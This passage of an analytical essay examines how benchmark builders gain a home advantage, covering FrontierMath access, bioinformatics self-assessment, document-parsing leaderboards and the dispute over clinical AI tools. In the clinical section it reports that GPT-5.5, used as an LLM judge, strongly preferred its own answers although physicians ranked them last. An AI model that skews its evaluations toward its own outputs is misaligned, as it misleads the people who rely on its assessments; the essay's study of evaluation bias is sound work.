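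Besiroglu also wrote that Epoch AI could check results independently using a held-out set that OpenAI hadn't seen. But Elliot Glazer, Epoch AI's lead mathematician, said this set was still in development. Although Glazer believed OpenAI's score was legitimate, The Decoder quoted him as saying that Epoch AI couldn't vouch for it until it had tested o3 on the new set. So when OpenAI announced its 25% score, nobody had measured o3 on problems that OpenAI didn't have.

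Epoch AI then clarified that OpenAI would receive the questions in the 50-problem held-out set but not the solutions. The economist Paul Romer argued in *A Harsh Lesson About the World of Tech* that this was inadequate and that a proper test would use problems nobody at OpenAI had seen in advance. He had a point, because a company with the questions can pay mathematicians to solve them or write similar ones for training. Withholding the solutions makes misuse more expensive, but the set isn't truly held out if OpenAI has the questions.

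OpenAI said it hadn't used FrontierMath to guide the development of o1 or o3, but its verbal promise to Epoch AI covered only training. As several people in the forum discussion noted, a developer can benefit from a test without training on it by running many experimental models on it and keeping the changes that raise the score. Epoch AI could only have offered other developers an occasional score.

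Epoch AI later ran o3 itself and got about 10%, as BusinessGhana reported. This doesn't show that OpenAI cheated, since its December results had included a lower score that matched Epoch AI's. Epoch AI suggested that OpenAI might have used a more powerful harness or let the model compute for longer. The two had also used different sets of problems, 180 for OpenAI and 290 for Epoch AI. Picking the luckiest of several versions can't explain much of the gap. If o3's true accuracy on 180 problems was 10%, the best of 20 independent, equally good versions would score only about 14%.

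FrontierMath has since added a harder section, Tier 4, for which Epoch AI withholds some of the questions as well as the solutions. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* gives figures that exclude 12 public problems.

| Section | OpenAI has questions and solutions | OpenAI has only the questions | OpenAI has neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tiers 1–3 (290 problems) | 237 | 53 | 0 |
| Tier 4 (48 problems) | 28 | 0 | 20 |

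Epoch AI used this division to check OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro. In Tiers 1–3, the model solved 52% of the problems whose solutions OpenAI has and 42% of the held-out problems. In Tier 4, it did better on the held-out problems, solving 55% of them and 25% of the others. Neither difference was statistically significant.

These results give no sign of a consistent advantage, but they can't rule one out. With only 53 problems in the smaller group, the ten-point difference in Tiers 1–3 has a margin of error of about 15 points, so the true advantage could be over 20 points or below zero. The two groups may also differ in difficulty. The held-out problems in Tier 4 could be easier, since an older model, GPT-5 Pro, also did better on them. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that five of the eight problems GPT-5 Pro solved in two runs were among the 20 that OpenAI doesn't have. It would help to compare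 these differences with those for models from Anthropic or Google, since neither company has either group of problems. If their models also do ten points worse on the 53 problems, those problems are probably just harder.

Keeping problems secret also makes mistakes in them harder to find, because outside mathematicians can't report errors in problems they aren't allowed to see. Withholding a solution from OpenAI doesn't correct errors in it. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* describes a June 2026 revision that addressed errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems, correcting 135 and removing 12. OpenAI still has exclusive access to part of the benchmark after the revision.

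Epoch AI has also avoided the need to hold out solutions by using problems that nobody has solved. *FrontierMath Erdős*, by Adamczewski and Bloom, presents 68 problems from a collection associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős, all open as of August 2026. A model has to prove or disprove each conjecture in the proof-checking language Lean, with a budget of $300 per problem. GPT-6 Astra solved 3% and four other AI systems solved none. No developer can have a complete solution in advance unless it has solved the problem itself, and Lean checks every proof by the same rules. However, the literature may already contain most of a solution, and few other fields have both important open questions and a program that can check the answers.

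### Private questions with a public design

For ordinary benchmarks, Truong and colleagues propose a compromise, which is to keep the content private and replace it regularly but publish the whole design. The content consists of the questions, the answer key, the rule for matching answers to the key and the method for combining the results into a score. The design specifies what the benchmark is supposed to measure and includes the evidence that it measures it.

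Their model is the SAT, the American college admission test. Its organisers keep current questions secret but publish detailed specifications and studies of how well scores predict college grades. Similarly, NIST tests face recognition software by running companies' algorithms on images it keeps private. By contrast, Stanford publishes nearly everything about its HELM benchmark, which lets anyone check the results but also lets developers train on the questions. Truong and colleagues also discuss private tests by companies that sell evaluations, which raise their own conflicts of interest.

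Some people prefer a fully open or fully secret test. Supporters of openness argue that anything hidden could conceal bias and favours people with inside access. They would deal with contamination by constantly adding new questions. Supporters of secrecy think that models can memorise so much that scores will stay meaningful only if the whole test is secret.

Part of the case for secrecy comes from economics. Truong and colleagues cite a model in which an evaluator announces two possible sets of weights but not which one it will use. Under certain conditions, this leads people to spread their effort across everything the evaluator might reward. If the makers of S didn't know whether lookups would make up 30% or 80% of a test, they would have more reason to improve S's answers to complex cases too.

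This argument depends on the evaluator and the developer being different people. When the promoter builds the test, it knows the weights but its rivals don't. Keeping the weights and scoring rules secret would then hide the choices that can favour the promoter's model. Truong and colleagues aren't entirely consistent about what should be secret, since they count the scoring rule as private but elsewhere include scoring criteria in the design that should be public.

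A promoter should therefore publish more than their definition of design requires, including the share of each kind of question, the scoring rules, the harness and a few sample questions with their rubrics. Keeping the remaining questions and reference answers private would preserve most of the protection against contamination. Epoch AI already does much of this for FrontierMath by publishing its prompt, compute limits, code and 12 sample problems.

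## How large the builder's advantage is when it has been measured

The simplest way to measure a builder's total advantage is to compare the same two models twice, once on a test by the promoter of one of them and once on a neutral test. If A is the promoter's model and B is a rival, then:

home advantage = A's lead over B on the test of A's promoter − A's lead over B on a neutral test

Suppose a tax authority with no stake in S or G writes a test that is half lookups and half complex cases. G scores 75% and S scores 72.5%, so S trails by 2.5 points. On its own company's test, where 80% of the questions are lookups, S leads by 5 points. Its home advantage is therefore 5 − (−2.5) = 7.5 points.

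The formula uses S's lead rather than its score because the second test may be harder for both models. The second test must also be neutral, because a test from G's company would include G's home advantage. S trails by 7.5 points on that company's test, which is 12.5 points worse than on its own company's test. The 12.5 points are the sum of S's home advantage of 7.5 points and G's of 5.

Subtracting leads only makes sense if a point means about the same on both tests. If every good model scores between 94% and 96% on an easy test, a one-point lead may mean as much as a ten-point lead on a hard one. Researchers can avoid this problem by recording only which model won, or where each one ranked, but then a loss by 0.1 points counts as much as a loss by 20. Ranks also depend on how many other models are in the comparison.

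### The same pairs, compared twice

The clearest measurement of the builder's advantage comes from genetics. The HumanMethylation450K BeadChip is a laboratory chip that measures methylation, a chemical change to DNA, at about 450,000 places in the human genome. Its raw readings need processing before analysis, and researchers have published dozens of methods for doing this. Buchka, Hapfelmeier and colleagues (2021), in *On the optimistic performance evaluation of newly introduced bioinformatic methods*, tracked these methods from one paper to the next.

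Suppose a team publishes method B with a comparison showing that it beats an existing method, A. Later, another team publishes method C and compares it with both A and B. The second team wants C to win but has no stake in whether A or B does better, so its comparison of A and B is neutral. Papers that only compare existing methods can also provide neutral comparisons.

Buchka and colleagues found 27 relevant studies. They used only pairs of methods that appeared both in the paper introducing the newer method and in at least one later neutral paper, and they counted a tie as half a win. They counted wins in two ways, by each paper's overall ranking and by substudy, since many papers contain several comparisons.

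| Unit | Pairs | Newer method's wins in introducing papers | Newer method's wins in neutral comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole papers | 19 | 18 of 19 (94.7%) | 49.5 of 77 (64.3%) |
| Substudies | 28 | 136.5 of 164 (83.2%) | 408.5 of 667 (61.2%) |

The home advantage is therefore about 30 percentage points when counted by paper and 22 when counted by substudy. The substudy figure is smaller because researchers often admit that their method loses in some situations, even when they rank it first overall.

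Newer methods should be better on average if a field makes any progress, and the neutral comparisons suggest that these were. Comparing the 94.7% with 50%, the rate for two equally good methods, would therefore count progress as bias. Buchka and colleagues can separate the two because they compare the same pairs of methods in both settings.

At these rates, a reader learns little from an announced win. Out of 100 new methods, about 64 would beat the older method in a neutral comparison, and about 95 would beat it in their own paper. Even if all 64 are among the 95, only 68% of the announced wins (64.3 / 94.7) would hold up, compared with the 64% chance a reader could have assigned knowing only that the method was newer.

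The figures are rough. With only 19 introducing comparisons, each one accounts for more than five percentage points of the result. The same methods and papers recur across comparisons, so Buchka and colleagues couldn't calculate ordinary confidence intervals. They didn't search the literature systematically or assess the quality of the papers. The person who recorded the results knew which papers were neutral, expected to find bias, and had to make judgment calls where graphs were unclear. Papers also combined the methods with different processing steps, and some methods changed between versions.

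The later papers may not be perfectly neutral either. The team behind C may have most wanted to beat B, the most recent competitor, and may have set B up less carefully than A. That would make the neutral rate too low and the home advantage too large. But some of the supposedly neutral researchers may have had connections to the team behind B, which would have the opposite effect.

### Researchers who grade their own methods

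Two older surveys found a similar pattern without comparing the same pairs twice. In *The self‐assessment trap*, Norel, Rice and Stolovitzky (2011) examined 57 systems biology papers whose authors had assessed their own methods. The authors' method came first in "an unreasonable majority of cases", and no paper reported a method that was good but not the best. Norel and colleagues partly blame journals, which often require researchers to compare their new method with others, forcing them to be "judge, jury and executioner".

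Most of the papers that reported their own method as the best performer used only one or two performance measures. When a paper used more than two, its method usually missed first place on at least one. Norel and colleagues take this as evidence of selective reporting, but an excellent method would show some of the same pattern. If a method has a 70% chance of coming first on each of five independent measures, its chance of coming first on all five is only 17%.

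The Simply Statistics blog post *The self-assessment trap* (2011) describes a conference on genome software where every speaker's table ranked the speaker's own program first and a program called Bowtie second. The writer concluded that Bowtie was the best. This is a reasonable inference, since rivals had no reason to favor Bowtie, but it is based on an anecdote about one meeting, told by a colleague of Bowtie's developer.

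Boulesteix and Eugster carried out the other survey for the 2013 version of their plea for neutral comparisons, written with Sabine Lauer. They looked at papers on classification methods in seven journals from 2010 to 2012 and found 55 that compared at least two methods on real data. Of these, 43 introduced a new method, and none concluded that it was worse than the existing ones. The 43 papers split fairly evenly between claiming that the new method was better in general, that it was about as accurate but had another advantage, and that it was about as good. The other 12 papers only compared existing methods, and five of them named no clear winner.

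Researchers rarely publish methods that don't work, so a record of 43 out of 43 doesn't show that any of the comparisons was unfair. Boulesteix and her co-authors imagine ten teams that have the same promising but useless idea. Eight get disappointing results and publish nothing. The ninth gets a good result by luck, the tenth keeps adjusting the method until it looks good on the available data, and readers see only those two papers.

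This kind of selection also affects Buchka and colleagues' figures. If teams publish a method only when it wins, some published methods will have won partly by luck and will do worse in later comparisons, even if the first test was fair. The 30-point gap therefore measures how much readers should discount an announced win, but the builder's choices within the test explain only part of it.

### Document parsing

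In current AI, document parsing offers the most material for a similar check. Document parsers turn scanned pages, PDFs or photographs into text and tables that other software can use. Specialised companies sell them, general-purpose models can do the same work, and many parser developers have published a benchmark.

Omer (2026), in *The Benchmark Creator Is Almost Always on the Podium*, collected 13 public leaderboards for Artifex, which has its own document engine. On ten of them, the benchmark's creator or sponsor was connected to one of the entries. All ten connected entries finished in the top three, and seven came first. Omer adds that if Artifex ever publishes a benchmark, its own engine will probably score near the top too.

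Chance can't explain this tally. If each leaderboard had 15 equally good entries, an affiliated entry would have a one-in-five chance of reaching the top three, and the chance of affiliated entries doing so on all ten would be about one in ten million. But the entries aren't equally good, and a team that cares enough about document parsing to build a benchmark probably also has one of the better parsers. The tally also leaves out some vendors' tests, such as Reducto's RD-TableBench. It shows that builders do well on their own tests, but measuring their home advantage also requires their results on other people's tests.

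### Where LlamaParse's lead comes from

ParseBench is one of the seven benchmarks whose builder came first, and its paper gives enough detail to show what makes up the lead. Zhang, Acosta and colleagues (2026), who wrote the paper, all work at LlamaIndex, which sells the parser LlamaParse. *ParseBench* compares 14 systems on about 2,000 pages from insurance, finance and government. LlamaParse's Agentic version came first with 84.9%, and the best outside system was Google's general-purpose model Gemini 3 Flash, with 71.0%.

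| Ability | LlamaParse Agentic | Gemini 3 Flash | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tables | 90.7% | 89.9% | 0.8 points |
| Complete and accurate text | 89.7% | 86.2% | 3.5 points |
| Data from charts | 78.1% | 64.8% | 13.3 points |
| Linking output to its place on the page | 80.6% | 56.0% | 24.6 points |
| Formatting that carries meaning, such as strikethrough | 85.2% | 58.4% | 26.8 points |
| Average | 84.9% | 71.0% | 13.9 points |

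LlamaParse leads in all five rows, but most of its overall lead comes from the last three abilities. According to Zhang and colleagues, earlier general benchmarks tested these only partly or not at all. On tables and text, which those benchmarks do cover, LlamaParse's average lead is about two points. If we treated those two abilities as a neutral test, its home advantage over Gemini would be about 12 points.

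That estimate is crude, because LlamaIndex wrote the table and text items too. It also leaves out the other three abilities, and Zhang and colleagues make a good case that these matter to a neutral buyer. An AI agent that misses the strikethrough on an old price, for example, may quote that price. For a buyer who needs all five abilities, the 14-point lead may be a fairer summary than the two-point one.

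The settings account for another part of the lead. Zhang and colleagues aimed to run the commercial general-purpose models at about one cent per page, close to LlamaParse Agentic's 1.2 cents, so they gave Gemini only minimal reasoning. High reasoning costs about four times as much and raised Gemini's score by about four points, which would cut LlamaParse's lead to about ten. Reducto's parser, which scored 67.8%, gained about five points in its more expensive mode. Zhang and colleagues publish these results, so readers can adjust for the settings. Their use of Gemini 3.0 Flash to draft the reference values for the charts, which human annotators then checked, may have helped Gemini.

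*ParseBench-2* (Doulcet, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes the successor that LlamaIndex released seven months later. The new benchmark has 4,317 pages, adds forms as a sixth ability, and penalises errors according to how badly they could mislead a reader. LlamaParse still came first, but its competitors were much closer.

| System | ParseBench, April 2026 | ParseBench-2, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
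| Best version of LlamaParse | 84.9 | 90.1 |
| Best general-purpose model | 71.0 (Gemini 3 Flash) | 85.7 (Claude Opus 5.5) |
| Reducto | 67.8 | 83.9 |
| Extend | 55.8 | 83.2 |

The pages, the scoring rules and the products all changed, so the columns aren't on the same scale and the smaller leads don't prove that LlamaParse's home advantage shrank. Its lead over Extend seems to have narrowed because Extend's score for charts rose from 1.6 to 85.1. Extend's score for tables barely changed, from 85.1 to 84.2.

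A new scoring rule alone is unlikely to have caused such a jump. Extend may have added chart extraction to its product, in which case LlamaParse's lead in April reflected a real weakness that Extend later fixed. Or LlamaIndex may have run Extend with chart extraction switched off in April and on in November, in which case much of the earlier lead came from the settings. Doulcet and colleagues note that several products' default settings still describe charts without extracting their data.

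Doulcet and colleagues also reduced one source of the builder's advantage. In at least three rounds, they checked the lowest-scoring pages of every parser, not just their own, for mistakes in the reference answers and the scoring.

Doulcet and colleagues had less defence against home advantage when they compared scoring methods. They first decided how many points to deduct for each type of error, and wrote test cases to express those decisions. Coding agents then revised LlamaIndex's scoring rules to fit the cases more closely. On the same cases, the new rules for tables scored 87.8 out of 100, compared with 58.2 for the best method from another benchmark. The researchers acknowledge that they used these cases for development. The other methods' developers had never seen the cases and may have disagreed with some of the penalties.

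### Home and away results

For other parsers, a result on an affiliated test can be compared with one from elsewhere. The first two rows below come from Omer's snapshot of September 1, 2026. In the last two, the affiliated-test result is from Omer and the other is from Zhang and colleagues.

| Parser | On its own or a sponsored test | Elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| HunyuanOCR (Tencent) | 1st on MORE | 18th on OmniDocBench |
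| olmOCR 2 (Allen Institute for AI) | 3rd on olmOCR-Bench | 21st of 22 on the table section of PDF Parse Bench |
| Extend | 1st on RealDocBench | Joint 7th of 14 on ParseBench |
| Reducto | 1st on LongExtractionBench | 4th of 14 on ParseBench |

All four rank lower on other tests, but this isn't strong evidence of home advantage. A parser that ranks first on its builder's own test can't rank higher on another, so some decline was almost inevitable. The tests also measure different tasks. Reducto won LongExtractionBench with a product for extracting data, while ParseBench tested its parser. ParseBench also isn't neutral between Reducto and LlamaParse, because LlamaIndex competes with both Reducto and Extend.

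The *HunyuanOCR Technical Report* (November 2025) ranked Tencent's model first on OmniDocBench. Newer models could also have pushed it down to 18th by September 2026, and the two results may come from different versions of the model or the benchmark. This doesn't explain why the model was still first on MORE in the same September snapshot, but MORE may have had fewer new entries.

The fall of olmOCR 2 is harder to explain by age or missing skills. In October 2025, Poznanski, Soldaini and Lo (2025), in *olmOCR 2*, reported the best results to date on olmOCR-Bench, their institute's own test, and listed tables among the model's biggest improvements over its predecessors. They trained it by rewarding outputs that passed small pass-or-fail checks, the same general kind that olmOCR-Bench uses to score models. According to Zhang and colleagues, the benchmark's table checks only test whether the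 right cells are next to each other. A model could become very good at passing such checks and still lose points on a test that looks at whole tables, even without any contamination.

One affiliated model, however, also did well on a test other than its team's own. The team that built MonkeyOCRv2 also built *MDPBench* (2026), a test of 3,400 document images in 17 languages, and Omer lists the model third on it with 83.3. The *OvisOCR3 Technical Report* (2026) gives the same score, along with 89.22 for MonkeyOCRv2 on Real5-OmniDocBench, a test of scanned and photographed pages derived from another team's benchmark. On that test the model, which has 0.7 billion parameters, narrowly beat general-purpose models as large as Qwen3-VL, which has 235 billion. Its good result on MDPBench is therefore probably not just a product of that test.

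Other teams' models can also beat MonkeyOCRv2 on MDPBench, the benchmark its own developers built. *PolyOCR-Venus* (2026) reports that a new model scored 3.7 points higher than MonkeyOCRv2 on it. The new model's developers ran that comparison, so they also had a stake in the result, but they didn't write the questions.

Similarly, OpenDataLab built OmniDocBench and also develops the parser MinerU, which Omer lists second on that benchmark with a score of 95.75. Omer's ten out of ten includes second and third places like these, although at least one outside model scored higher in each case.

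None of this gives a figure as clear as Buchka and colleagues' 30 points, but the leaderboards could be used for a similar count. For example, ParseBench is neutral between Reducto and Extend, because LlamaIndex competes with both and has no stake in which does better. Reducto led Extend by 12 points on ParseBench and by 0.7 on ParseBench-2. To measure Extend's home advantage over Reducto, one would compare these results with which of them wins on RealDocBench, Extend's own test. The full count would repeat this for every pair of parsers that meets both on one parser's own test and on a third party's.

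### Tests that a rival won

Developers sometimes publish tests that another company's model wins. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) describes one that Google DeepMind released on November 24, 2026. The test contains 544 easy questions, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in families of four close variants, and a model gets credit for a family under the strictest measure only if it answers every variant correctly on all four runs.

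Kelly and colleagues report a top score of 92.4% on this measure. *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent* (Rojas, 2026) attributes that score to OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. Another OpenAI model, GPT-6.2 Sol, came second, and Google's Gemini 4 Neon came third.

Google could still have had a home advantage despite this result. Gemini might have finished fifth on a neutral test, and a four-point advantage isn't enough for a model that is really six points behind to win. Under Omer's criterion, Gemini's third place would even count as another case of a builder's model finishing in the top three.

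The way Kelly and colleagues chose the questions could also have worked against Google. They kept a question for developing a family only if at least one of five models made a mistake on it in four attempts. Two of the five were Google's, two were Anthropic's and one was OpenAI's, so a question had more chances to be included because a Google model failed it. The effect is probably small, because all five were older than the models at the top of the final ranking.

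The result is better evidence that GPT-6.2 Astra is reliable on easy questions than that the test was free of bias. Google had no reason to make an OpenAI model look good, so its test supports Astra's reliability more strongly than an OpenAI test with the same result would.

OpenAI had done something similar with GDPval, a test of realistic work tasks from 44 occupations that it launched in September 2025. Experienced professionals compared the models' work with a human professional's without knowing which was which. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 came first, matching or beating the human in just under half of the comparisons, while OpenAI's GPT-5 did so in around 40%. OpenAI said that Claude did especially well on presentation, such as the layout of slides, and GPT-5 on accuracy. A company that wanted its own model to win could have defended a rubric that gave more weight to accuracy. Using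 the experts' overall preferences made it harder to favour one model in this way. Other organisations have since re-run the test.

These two cases show that developers sometimes publish tests they lose, but not how often, because the cases are known examples of a rival winning, not a random sample of tests. Both companies also had something to gain from publishing. GDPval showed that AI models were approaching professionals at paid work, which is good publicity for OpenAI even if Claude was slightly closer. Google could present Humanity's First Exam as exposing a weakness in every company's models. A company that sells only a document parser has much less to gain from publishing a test on which its parser comes ninth.

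Selective publication could produce Omer's tally even if every test were fair. Suppose developers of document parsers built 40 tests, and their own entries came first on seven, second or third on eight, and lower on the other 25. If they published only the seven tests they won and three of those where they came second or third, the public would see ten tests, all with an affiliated entry in the top three, even though such entries reached the top three on only 15 of the 40.

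Outsiders don't know how many tests stay unpublished, so they can't tell how much of the tally is due to those omissions. Baack and colleagues found 36 developer-made benchmarks in the 2025 release announcements, and they didn't choose them by who won. Counting the winners on those benchmarks would therefore give a better sample than a few famous cases, though it would still miss the tests that a developer built, lost and never mentioned.

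## Claims to beat specialised models: the dispute over clinical tools

Comparisons between specialised and general-purpose models are especially sensitive to who built the test, because a specialised model serves a narrow group of users, handles a narrow range of requests and often answers in a fixed format. S, the tax model, might answer in three lines and name the relevant rule, because tax advisers want to check it. If a test includes requests for a friendly letter to a client, S will do badly on them. Members of the public judging the answers may also prefer G's longer explanations. If the builder leaves out the letters and asks tax advisers to judge, S gains on both counts, so two honest builders could reach opposite results.

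In June 2026, two studies disagreed about OpenEvidence, an AI tool that answers doctors' questions with citations to the medical literature. It is free for US clinicians and earns money from advertising. Palmer (2026), in *Clinical chatbots are taking medicine by storm. Should doctors trust them?*, puts the company's value at $12 billion. Researchers at NYU Langone Health, a New York hospital system, found that general-purpose models gave better answers than OpenEvidence and a competitor, UpToDate Expert AI. Two weeks later, another team found that physicians preferred OpenEvidence to three general-purpose models. OpenEvidence had supplied that team's questions, recruited the physicians and paid them.

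### The NYU study

The first version was a preprint from December 2025. *Generalist Large Language Models Outperform Clinical Tools on Medical Benchmarks* (Vishwanath, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) compared GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 with the two clinical tools on 1,000 items from two public benchmarks. Half the items came from MedQA, a set of multiple-choice questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam.

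The other half came from HealthBench, which OpenAI built. It contains 5,000 conversations between a model and either a member of the public or a health professional. The model under test replies to the last message, and an LLM judge checks the reply against a rubric that physicians helped write for that conversation. Vishwanath and colleagues used OpenAI's GPT-4.1 as the only judge.

Nature Medicine published the reviewers' comments and the authors' answers in a *Peer Review File*. One reviewer objected that OpenAI had built the benchmark, the judge and one of the best-scoring models. The reviewer argued that even if no answers had leaked, this overlap would favour models trained towards the same style, especially on subjective qualities such as communication. The reviewer also pointed out that both benchmarks were public, so the answers could have been in the general-purpose models' training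 data. Another reviewer thought it very likely that OpenAI had used inside knowledge of HealthBench to develop later GPT models, though neither reviewer offered direct evidence of this.

The authors largely agreed. They replaced GPT-4.1 with a panel of GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, which decided by majority vote. The panel therefore included all three general-purpose models in the revised comparison but neither clinical tool, which the authors acknowledged in the paper. At the reviewers' and the editor's request, they also added a test judged by physicians.

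The test used a sample of 100 queries that clinicians had typed into NYU Langone's private GPT system during routine care. Twelve US physicians, three per answer, scored the answers from 1 to 4 on correctness, completeness, safety and clarity, without knowing which system had written them. The comparison also included the AI summaries at the top of Google's search results, as an example of what any doctor can get for free.

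| System | Average score | Queries refused |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3.62 | 1–3% |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.54 | 1–3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 3.52 | 1–3% |
| Google AI Overview | 3.27 | 6% |
| OpenEvidence | 3.24 | 1–3% |
| UpToDate Expert AI | 3.17 | 19% |

All 12 physicians ranked the three general-purpose models above the two clinical tools. They agreed much less about individual answers. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for chance agreement, was between 0.10 and 0.20. This noise makes single scores unreliable but mostly averages out over hundreds of them.

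The general-purpose models also won on MedQA and HealthBench. But after the second round of review, the authors described the physicians' scores as their main evidence and HealthBench as supplementary.

In *what did they actually measure?* (2026), the blogger galsapir points out that the significance tests used only the 74 queries that all six systems answered. This probably helped UpToDate, because the queries it refused didn't count against it. A bigger objection is that the systems differed most in clarity and least in correctness. OpenEvidence scored only 2.84 for clarity, and Vishwanath and colleagues themselves attribute its weakness to communication rather than knowledge.

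The published scores suggest that clarity doesn't explain all of Gemini's lead over OpenEvidence. If the overall score is a plain average of the four dimensions, OpenEvidence averaged about 3.37 on the three other than clarity. Gemini must have averaged at least 3.49 on those three, even if it scored a perfect 4 for clarity. By the same calculation, GPT's and Claude's leads could have come entirely from clarity.

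In their notes on low-scoring answers, the physicians also mentioned missing safety information 12 times for OpenEvidence and two to four times for each general-purpose model. However, the notes were optional, and the authors sorted them into categories afterwards. The systems didn't differ significantly in how often the physicians directly flagged answers as harmful.

### The OpenEvidence study

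OpenEvidence approached a second group of researchers three days after the NYU paper came out, according to Palmer. The group released its preprint less than two weeks later. In *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries*, Feng, Patel and colleagues (2026) compared OpenEvidence with GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8.

The questions came from doctors who used OpenEvidence between June 7 and 14, 2026. The sample contained 100 questions from each of 36 specialties, half with information about a patient and half without. It excluded follow-up questions and tasks such as translation, documentation and summarising. Claude Opus 4.6 lightly reworded the questions to remove identifying details.

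OpenEvidence then emailed 12,000 US physicians, of whom 214 responded and 149 (1.2% of those contacted) completed the evaluation. Each physician saw questions from their own specialty, with two unlabelled answers side by side. On each of five dimensions, they chose the better answer or called it a tie. In the main analysis they saw only the text of the answers, while about a third of the physicians also saw the citations. The physicians rated answers to 620 of the OpenEvidence questions and 187 HealthBench questions.

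None of the study's authors is affiliated with OpenEvidence. The company helped them design the data collection, carried it out and paid the physicians. The researchers specified the statistical analysis in advance, and Feng ran it without knowing which system was which. They also published all the questions, answers and ratings, so outsiders can check the calculations, but not how OpenEvidence drew the questions from its logs.

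The main result is a win difference, the share of comparisons a system wins minus the share it loses. For example, OpenEvidence beat GPT-5.5 on accuracy in 45.0% of their comparisons and lost in 14.7%, a win difference of about 30 points. Each figure below is the average of OpenEvidence's win differences against its three rivals.

| Dimension | OpenEvidence's questions | HealthBench questions |
|---|---|---|
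| Accuracy | 24.7% | 14.1% |
| Clinical utility | 29.6% | 24.7% |
| Source quality | 38.8% | 27.6% |
| Verifiability | 26.2% | 25.3% |
| Completeness | 30.9% | 18.8% |

OpenEvidence is ahead in every row. On OpenEvidence's own questions, Claude scored −1.5% for accuracy, Gemini scored −2.1%, and GPT-5.5 came last at −21.1%.

The 24.7% win difference measures how much more often physicians preferred OpenEvidence's answers for accuracy, not how much more accurate those answers were. Many comparisons ended in a tie, and physicians often thought one answer was only somewhat better. When Feng and colleagues counted only the comparisons where a physician called one answer "much better", OpenEvidence's win difference for accuracy fell to 9.6%.

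The low completion rate is a problem if the physicians who took part like OpenEvidence's style more than the rest do, and an email from the company could easily attract its admirers. Feng and colleagues partly checked this by comparing physicians with and without an OpenEvidence account. The win difference for accuracy, including physicians who saw citations, was 33.8% among users and 22.6% among non-users. Familiarity may have increased the lead, but non-users still preferred OpenEvidence's answers. The 71 non-users who finished the survey could also have been unusual in other ways, since they made up only 1.0% of the non-users contacted.

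### Where the questions came from

The two studies differ in almost every part of their design.

| | NYU study | OpenEvidence study |
|---|---|---|
| Clinicians' queries | 100, sent to NYU's GPT system | 620, sent to OpenEvidence |
| Public benchmark items | 500 from MedQA, 500 from HealthBench | 187 from HealthBench |
| Physicians | 12, with no known matching by specialty | 149, matched by specialty |
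| Their task | Score each answer from 1 to 4 | Choose the better of two answers |
| Access to OpenEvidence | Browser | API |
| Date of OpenEvidence's answers | September 2025 for public items, February 2026 for queries | June 2026 |
| GPT and Claude versions | GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 |

The most obvious explanation for the opposite results is that each set of queries came from people who had already chosen one kind of tool. In *Generalist Versus Specialist* (Spichak, 2026), Adam Rodman, a physician who wasn't involved in the NYU study, describes using OpenEvidence for simple lookups, such as drug doses, and a general-purpose model for tricky cases. If many doctors do the same, the two sets of queries favour different tools, like the logs of the two tax models.

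The few published examples fit this explanation. The only NYU query that galsapir could find in the paper is a request for a patient-friendly list of warning signs for back pain, a writing task that doctors don't usually open a reference tool for. The questions that Feng and colleagues print include "What happens to free T3 levels during pregnancy?" and one about the size at which a lung nodule counts as a mass. They also excluded documentation and summarising, which are among the tasks that general-purpose chatbots are good at.

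Eric Oermann, the NYU study's senior author, told Palmer that NYU's doctors tended to ask short questions, while the questions in Feng's study were far longer. But all 20 randomly chosen questions in Feng and colleagues' appendix are one sentence long. The type of task therefore seems a better explanation than length.

Feng and colleagues' HealthBench results directly check how much the origin of the questions matters. The physicians, the five dimensions and the method of comparison stayed much the same, and only the questions came from somewhere else. OpenEvidence's win difference for accuracy fell from 24.7% to 14.1%, so its own questions can't explain the little over half of its lead that remained.

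Even the size of the drop is uncertain. If we treat the two samples as independent, the published margins of error put the 10.6-point difference between −2 and 23 points. OpenAI built HealthBench, so it isn't a neutral source either. GPT-5.5's win difference for accuracy rose from −21.1% on OpenEvidence's questions to −8.0% on HealthBench, while Claude's fell from −1.5% to −9.1%. These changes suggest that HealthBench favours OpenAI's model, but they could also be due to chance.

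HealthBench also provides the best evidence that the origin of the questions isn't the main cause of the disagreement. Both studies used its questions but found opposite winners. The general-purpose models won when LLM judges applied HealthBench's rubrics, and OpenEvidence won when physicians chose between pairs of answers.

### Who judged the answers, and how

Feng and colleagues' data make it less likely that LLM judges favoured the general-purpose models only because they were judging their own answers. The researchers gave GPT-5.5, Gemini and Claude the same pairs of answers that the physicians had seen, again without names. These judges generally agreed that OpenEvidence was best, even though none of them was an OpenEvidence model.

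The judges did badly at ranking the other systems. Feng and colleagues measured agreement with Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings are identical, −1 when they are reversed and 0 when they agree on half of the pairs of systems.

| Judge | Average tau with physicians | Pairs of systems in the same order |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.467 | 73% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.267 | 63% |
| All three LLM judges together | −0.067 | 47% |
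| GPT-5.5 | −0.200 | 40% |

(The last column converts tau into a share, assuming no ties between systems.) GPT-5.5 strongly preferred its own answers for accuracy and clinical utility, although the physicians ranked them last. A judge that puts OpenEvidence first, as the physicians did, automatically agrees with them on three of the six pairs, so its tau can't be negative. GPT-5.5 and the combined panel each had a negative tau on at least one dimension, so they must have put another system first there. The judges also reported larger gaps than the physicians did. Feng and colleagues ran the judges with minimal reasoning, so judges in a more careful setup might agree better with physicians.

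Rubrics are a more plausible cause of the HealthBench reversal than self-preference. A HealthBench judge has to apply the rubric even if an expert would care more about something else. In *Benchmark bickering*, Kucharski reports OpenEvidence's complaint that one of its answers scored 20% lower because it lacked a particular email header. A physician choosing between two answers can ignore the header. Feng and colleagues cite evidence that such paired choices are more accurate than rubrics in expert fields. However, a physician may also prefer a persuasive answer that leaves out something a good rubric would include.

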